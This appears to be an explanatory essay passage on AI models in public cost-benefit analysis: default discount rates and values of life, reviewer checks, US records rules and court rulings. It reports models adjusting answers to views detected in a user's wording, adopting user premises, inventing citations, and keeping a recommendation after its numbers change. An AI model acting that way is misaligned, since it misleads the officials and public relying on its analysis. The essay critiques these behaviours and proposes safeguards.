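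Public deliberation usually means a citizens' assembly, in which residents chosen by lot hear from experts and from the people affected, then discuss the question over several days. Unlike survey respondents, they have time to weigh reasons. An assembly is too slow and expensive for one bus contract, but could be justified for a VSL that will apply to hundreds of decisions. Its conclusions depend heavily on who briefs the members, and people who aren't born yet can't take part.

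Leaving the choice of values to the user is right when the user bears the consequences. A charity deciding how to spend its own donations can use whatever discount rate its donors accept. The case for letting a trade association or a ministry choose is much weaker, because other people will bear the health effects or the costs.

For a public decision, it seems best to use official values for the main result where they exist, and to let the elected body depart from them if it says so in writing before it sees any results. An assembly could review the defaults every few years. Anyone who disagrees with the values used can compare their own with the breakeven values to see whether the advice would change.

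### One default for everyone, or a different one for each user

If nobody specifies the values, the model's defaults determine them, and thousands of cities may be using the same model. Suppose 1,000 cities are choosing between the same electric and diesel buses, with a VSL of $10 million. If half of their consultants use a discount rate of 3% and half use 7%, about 500 cities will get advice to buy electric. If all 1,000 instead use a model that defaults to 3%, they will all get that advice, and a new version that defaults to 7% will switch it to diesel for all of them, even though no government has changed its mind.

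Such uniformity makes results comparable, as an official default does. But an official default has an author, a date and published reasons, and people who dislike it know whom to lobby. A model's default may have none of these. Uniformity also removes a useful warning, because when two consultants disagree about the buses, the council learns that the answer depends on the consultants' choices and can ask what they were.

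A developer could avoid imposing one default by letting the model adopt each user's values, but this risks the model telling users what they want to hear. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, describes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* how this can happen without anyone asking for it. A model may adjust its answer to fit a view it detects in the wording of a question. Over a long conversation, it may also start to treat the user's premises as established facts. For example, if an official calls a rule "costly" in the first message, the model may assume by the tenth that the rule is costly.

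Models can resist some of this pressure. Ascher reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when instructed to be candid, generally declined to make legal arguments that were objectively wrong. Such candour helps less with normative parameters, because neither a 2% nor a 7% discount rate is objectively wrong. A model could defend 7% to a business group and 2% to an environmental charity without making a false statement.

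Ascher recommends telling models to look for substantial counterarguments before they reach a conclusion, to flag contested claims and to cover competing schools of thought. Users should avoid prompts that contain the conclusion they want. A more direct remedy for a cost-benefit analysis is for the model to ask which discount rate and VSL to use. If the user doesn't know, the model can use the official values, label them as its own choice and report the breakeven values. That way, it doesn't settle the question for everyone or guess the answer from the user's politics. Some users will ignore the label, so developers should also publish the values their models use by default.

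### Six checks for a reviewer

The order matters, because there is no point in debating the discount rate behind a total that is wrong.

1. Recompute the total from the stated inputs. The analysis fails if the answer differs by more than rounding. It is worth trying other discount rates, since a wrong total may be the right total at a different rate. If the bus analysis states 3% but reports +$5.0 million, the code probably used 2%.

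2. Open the guidance that the analysis cites, and confirm that it exists, is in force and covers this kind of decision. Signs of failure include a discount rate from the 2023 version of Circular A-4, which the government has withdrawn, the UK's old 3.5%, or a rate that was only ever meant for leases.

3. Look for values buried inside other inputs. Suppose the draft values soot at $360,000 a ton and the buses avoid 5 tons a year. That is $1.8 million a year. If it covers only the 0.15 deaths, the figure contains a VSL of $12 million, whatever the table says. The sign of failure is that changing the VSL leaves the total unchanged. A figure per ton may also contain a discount rate, because some deaths occur years after exposure. A social cost of carbon always contains one.

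4. Check that costs and benefits use the same rate, and that both allow for inflation or neither does. Spread over fifteen years at 2.4%, the $40 million purchase costs $3.2 million a year, less than the yearly benefit of $3.5 million. If the draft instead uses the repayments on a 5% bank loan, the cost is $3.9 million a year and diesel appears to win. But the loan rate includes inflation and the benefits don't. The sign of failure is a yearly cost that the reviewer can't reproduce at the stated rate. Some analysts deliberately discount climate damage at a lower rate than other effects, and that choice needs its own row in the table.

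5. Change one value and request the whole analysis again in a new session. At a discount rate of 5%, electric buses fall short by $3.7 million, so the text should now recommend diesel. The analysis fails if it still recommends electric, or if it has found new benefits that make up the difference. The recommendation then never depended on the calculation. The reviewer should also try a change that ought to make no difference to the advice, such as raising the VSL to $12 million.

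6. Read the prompts, including the vendor's standing instructions. Signs of failure are a request that names the answer ("explain why the electric fleet is good value"), a discount rate that changed after an unwelcome result, and drafts that are missing from the published set.

A second AI system, preferably from a different company, can do much of the first four checks, but a person still has to read what it finds. Ascher advises agencies not to use a language model where checking its work would take as much effort as doing it. Agencies should also generate no more text than their staff have time to review, and put more senior people on the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm.

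Skerry (2026) is more pessimistic in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen. Reviewers would have to verify every item a model relied on and look for evidence it had missed, which Skerry thinks would probably take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves. That may be true of a national air-quality rule that rests on thousands of studies, but probably not of the bus analysis, which has about half a dozen inputs. Even a very large analysis usually has few enough normative parameters for one person to check them in a day or two.

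A reviewer can also approve an analysis without checking it properly. Bridget Dooling, the legal scholar who found that agencies use AI without acknowledging it, calls having a "human in the loop" an "impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public", according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). An agency could test its reviewers by putting a withdrawn discount rate into one draft in ten and counting how many notice. If most reviewers miss it, their signatures on the other drafts are weak evidence that those drafts were properly checked.

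### What US agencies have to disclose and keep

A law that Congress passed in December 2022 requires US agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The EPA's 2025 inventory has 82 items, according to National Law Review. One is a pilot in which generative AI summarises public comments and drafts replies. The EPA does not classify it as high-impact, on the grounds that its output is not the principal basis for any decision. Such an inventory shows that an agency uses AI, but not whether a model chose the discount rate for a particular rule.

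In its *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, raised the concern that AI could displace human discretion. Skerry quotes the statement's suggestion that agencies might prioritize transparency to make their systems legitimate and easier to review. In October 2025 the legal group Democracy Forward sued four federal bodies for records about AI in deregulation, and the case was still open when Skerry wrote in May 2026.

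Public Citizen would prefer agencies not to use AI in rulemaking at all, and Skerry specifically rejects it for regulatory impact analysis, which includes cost-benefit analysis. One reason is that models invent facts, miss evidence and handle long documents poorly. Another is that writing a rule involves value judgements, such as how much clean air is worth when nobody can put a figure on it, and a machine can't make moral decisions. Skerry expects agencies to use AI anyway, so he also lists safeguards. The first is for agencies to disclose which AI they use, when and how, with a plain-language explanation and a clear notice on every document that AI helped to write. Others include testing before use, human verification and public reports that compare AI systems with the human alternative.

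The objection about errors depends on how good the models are, and they have improved quickly. The objection about value judgements would apply even to a perfect model, but answering it doesn't require a ban, because a person can choose the discount rate and the VSL and leave the arithmetic to the model. This second objection is a strong argument for recording who chose each value, which Skerry's safeguards do not explicitly include.

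Federal agencies might not keep prompts long enough for anyone to read them. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued on 21 August, explains which AI materials agencies have to keep. A prompt is probably a federal record if the agency saves it in its own system and staff circulate it or use it for official business. Query results that nobody acts on are probably not records. Even a prompt that is a record may be an "intermediary" one, which the agency can destroy once it has produced the document the prompt helped to create.

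Suppose an agency economist runs an analysis 20 times and publishes the result the minister will like. On a plain reading of the National Archives' guidance, the 19 unused results are probably not records, and the agency may be free to delete the prompt behind the published one. A reviewer would need those results and that prompt to detect the selection. The National Archives leaves most of these decisions to each agency and does not cover what agencies must keep for lawsuits. However, it gives the example that an agency may decide it has to keep the prompts it used to search its files for a freedom-of-information request, because it may later have to document the search. The same reasoning would justify keeping any prompt that set a VSL. A commissioner outside the federal government can write into the contract that the supplier must hand over every prompt and draft.

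### What courts are likely to ask

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, the agency has to show that it considered the evidence and gave rational reasons, including in its cost-benefit analysis. In 2023 a federal appeals court found that the Securities and Exchange Commission had acted arbitrarily in issuing a rule, partly because it had not done a proper cost-benefit analysis. The agency had published 179 pages explaining the rule and answering comments, so a long explanation is not enough by itself.

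Many lawyers expect the same standard to cause trouble for agencies that use AI. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, note that a main feature of the act is that it forces policymakers to explain their reasoning cogently in writing. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, said at a panel that a court will look for a rational link between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its decision. The court may not find that link if the agency can't tell how an AI system reached its answer, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials have also warned that courts may overturn actions in which agencies used AI.

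Disclosure is harder when an outside company supplies the model. The Center for Progressive Reform points out that SweetREX, a government tool for finding regulations to cut, runs mainly on Google's Gemini, so the government is unlikely to know fully how the model was trained. Skerry cites a legal analysis suggesting that an agency may have to explain in court how its AI tool was designed and fine-tuned, how staff prompted it and how they checked its answers.

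For normative parameters, this problem is serious only if the agency relied on the model's default, because it would then have to explain a number it never had a reason for. If the agency specified a 3% discount rate and gave its reasons, it can defend that rate without knowing how Gemini works internally.

The first rulings involving generative AI concern grants rather than rules or cost-benefit analyses, but several bear on this point. In May 2026 federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the government had acted unconstitutionally when it cancelled more than $100 million in humanities grants. According to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, DOGE staff had used ChatGPT to decide which grants promoted diversity, equity and inclusion without telling it how they defined the term. The Miami Herald reports that the judge found the prompts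 ill-defined and lacking context.

The government argued that any discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon replied that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument" (quoted in Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*) and that using it was no excuse. An agency that asks for an analysis without specifying a discount rate is in a similar position, because it has left a contested question to the model. The ruling rested on the Constitution, so it doesn't directly govern a badly explained discount rate, but a court would probably be just as unimpressed by the excuse that the model chose the rate.

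Another ruling shows why reviewers should open every source. In a decision reported in early September 2026, federal judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked new HHS conditions on grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports that, of seven articles cited in the department's notices, two appeared to be invented and three others were not in the journals named. Cooper called this a hallmark of AI-generated citations and found the changes "likely arbitrary and capricious". A reviewer doing the second check in the list above would have caught all five in an afternoon.

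When an agency chooses its value assumptions can also matter. Law & Crime's *'Appears contrived'* describes a judge who criticised the administration for using AI to write an after-the-fact justification for cutting public health funding in certain states. The decision seemed to have come from OMB, with a different motive from the one HHS gave. An agency that picks its discount rate after deciding on a rule risks the same criticism. A dated entry in the table of value assumptions is some evidence that the agency chose the rate first, provided that the prompts confirm the date.

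If an agency leaves the "who chose it" line out of the table because an entry such as "the model, no reason given" might look bad in court, the information may still come out. In *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*, federal judge Young (2025) granted a request about AI use from the American Public Health Association and others, who wanted a fuller record of how the government had terminated grants. The order is a weak precedent because it is a few lines long and gives no reasons on this point, but it shows that a court can ask about AI use.

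Another post on Notice & Comment argues that rules for AI can, and perhaps should, develop from agencies' own practice rather than come from judges. Agencies know their own work better than courts do, and they could adopt a table of value assumptions without waiting for a lawsuit. But an agency that wants a particular answer has little reason to make its choices easy to challenge.

Courts may also lose the power to strike down a rule for everyone. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Administrative Procedure Act gives them that power, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the Court decides it doesn't, a company or city that proves an analysis was arbitrary might win relief only for itself, and the rule could still apply to everyone who didn't sue.
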